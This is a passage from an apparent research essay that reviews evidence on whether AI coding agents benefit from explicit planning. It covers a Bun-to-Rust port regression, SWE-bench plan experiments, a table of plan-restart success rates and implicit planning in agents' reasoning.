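Sumner lists 19 known regressions, all since fixed, that got past the compiler, the reviewers and the tests. One came from a line that both added a file to a list and asserted that the result was correct. In Zig, that line runs in every build. The Rust version used `debug_assert!`, which the compiler leaves out of release builds, so the program still added the file in debug builds but not in the release builds that users ran.

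This account comes from an engineer whose employer makes the model, but outsiders can check part of it. Willison (2026) searched the Claude Code program for traces of the new Bun and found the names of 563 source files, including Rust files from Bun. He concluded that the port was running on users' computers.

Agents do much worse when they have to choose the design themselves. In SlopCodeBench, they passed the tests of core features at 64.6% of stages at the start of a problem and 35.5% at the end. But the Bun port also had visible tests, a newer model, a much larger budget and an engineer who corrected the process when it went wrong, so the difference can't be attributed to the existing design alone.

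### Experiments that add or remove a plan

A direct test would have the same model build the same programs with the same immediate checks, once with a planning step and once without. The model would also have to decide how to divide each program into modules, since foresight should matter most there. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. Several studies are similar, but most use repairs to existing projects, where the modules have already been chosen.

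Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, compared agents that started work immediately with agents that first wrote a plan. They tested two models in two agent programs on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. Writing a plan raised the share of problems solved by 1.8 to 2.4 percentage points in all four combinations. Each gain is only about ten problems, so chance could explain any one of them, but the consistency suggests a small real benefit. Both models have only about 30 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the strongest models.

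*Structurally Aligned Subtask-Level Memory for Software Engineering Agents* (2026) reports a similar result. Forcing an agent to work through fixed stages raised its success rate by only one percentage point, from 52.2%. The paper suggests that current models already plan well without being told to. Another possible explanation is that those particular stages weren't very useful.

A plan by a stronger model can make a much larger difference. Patel, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PAUSE*, took failed runs by two small models and restored each one to a point shortly before its first edit to the source code. The agent then continued with the same files, conversation and remaining budget. These are the shares of failed runs that succeeded the second time:

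| How the run continued | Qwen3-coder, 223 runs | Devstral-small, 174 runs |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | 4.0% | 8.0% |
| Asked to reconsider its reasoning | 5.8% | 9.8% |
| Plan from the same model | 5.4% | 11.5% |
| Plan from Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 9.9% | 6.9% |
| Plan from Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13.9% | 16.7% |
| Plan from GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.4% | 30.5% |

Plans from the same model helped little, so the benefit depended on the content of the plan. Each plan included the likely cause of the problem, the code to change and the intended repair. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore did much of the difficult work, and its success could be due to better diagnosis as much as to planning. The comparison also puts plans from the same model at a disadvantage, because the researchers chose tasks that the model had already failed.

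Poor plans can do harm. Patel and colleagues also restarted 178 runs that had originally succeeded. With no plan, 10 of them failed the second time. Ten also failed with plans from GPT-5.6 Sol, but 26 failed with plans from Qwen3-30B-Thinking, a much weaker model.

Incomplete plans can also be a problem. In *From Plan to Action* (2026), two models reproduced the reported bug more consistently with no plan than with a plan that left out only the reproduction step. GPT-5 mini did much worse when the plan left out validating the repair. That result is evidence about feedback at least as much as about planning, because validation is how the model finds out that a repair is wrong.

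SlopCodeBench is the exception, because its agents choose the modules. When only the tests for each stage's new features are counted, the prompt that required a written plan lowered GPT 5.5's share of stages passed from 28.1% to 24.0% and raised GPT 5.4's from 23.5% to 25.0%. But the agents never saw the tests or their results, so the comparison doesn't show how well immediate errors could replace a plan.

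Plans in real projects may contain little about design. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) examined plan files that developers had saved in open-source projects. The plans most often covered the steps to take, the files to change and how to test the result. None of them explored alternative designs. The paper identifies whether plan files affect outcomes as the most pressing open question.

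### Planning inside the model's reasoning

A model may still plan after the planning step is removed. Thangarajah and colleagues distinguish explicit planning, in which the model writes a plan before it acts, from implicit planning, which shows in how it divides the work, when it stops exploring and what it does after a failure. A model can also plan in the reasoning it writes before an edit. When the shop's agent gets the request about declined cards, it might reason that another provider would use different codes, and define a type for the decline reasons straight away. The harness (the program that runs the model and passes it the error messages) would record only an edit followed by a passing test.

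Agents often do a lot of work before their first edit, even if nobody asks for a plan. Patel and colleagues examined 476 runs in which Qwen3-coder changed a project's source code. In the median run, the first such edit came 60% of the way through, after the agent had read files, run commands and tried to reproduce the bug. This kind of investigation isn't the same as working out the later consequences of a design, but it goes well beyond reacting to errors.

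Written plans are also a poor guide to how much an agent plans. *RigorBench* (2026) reports that agents rarely wrote a plan before coding unless the harness required one. An agent without that requirement built a date parser in small steps, testing constantly. The paper suggests that frequent testing and recovery can make up for less discipline elsewhere, but this is a single example, and the agent may also have planned in its reasoning.

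So an agent that succeeds in a harness with no planning step isn't necessarily reactive. Limiting the model's reasoning wouldn't show whether it is, because that would also make the model worse at understanding error messages. Researchers could instead give two copies of an agent the same first request and tell only one of them that the shop may add a second provider next year. A purely reactive agent would return the provider's decline code in both cases. If the copy told about the second provider hid the code more often, the agent would be using information about the future that no error message had given it.
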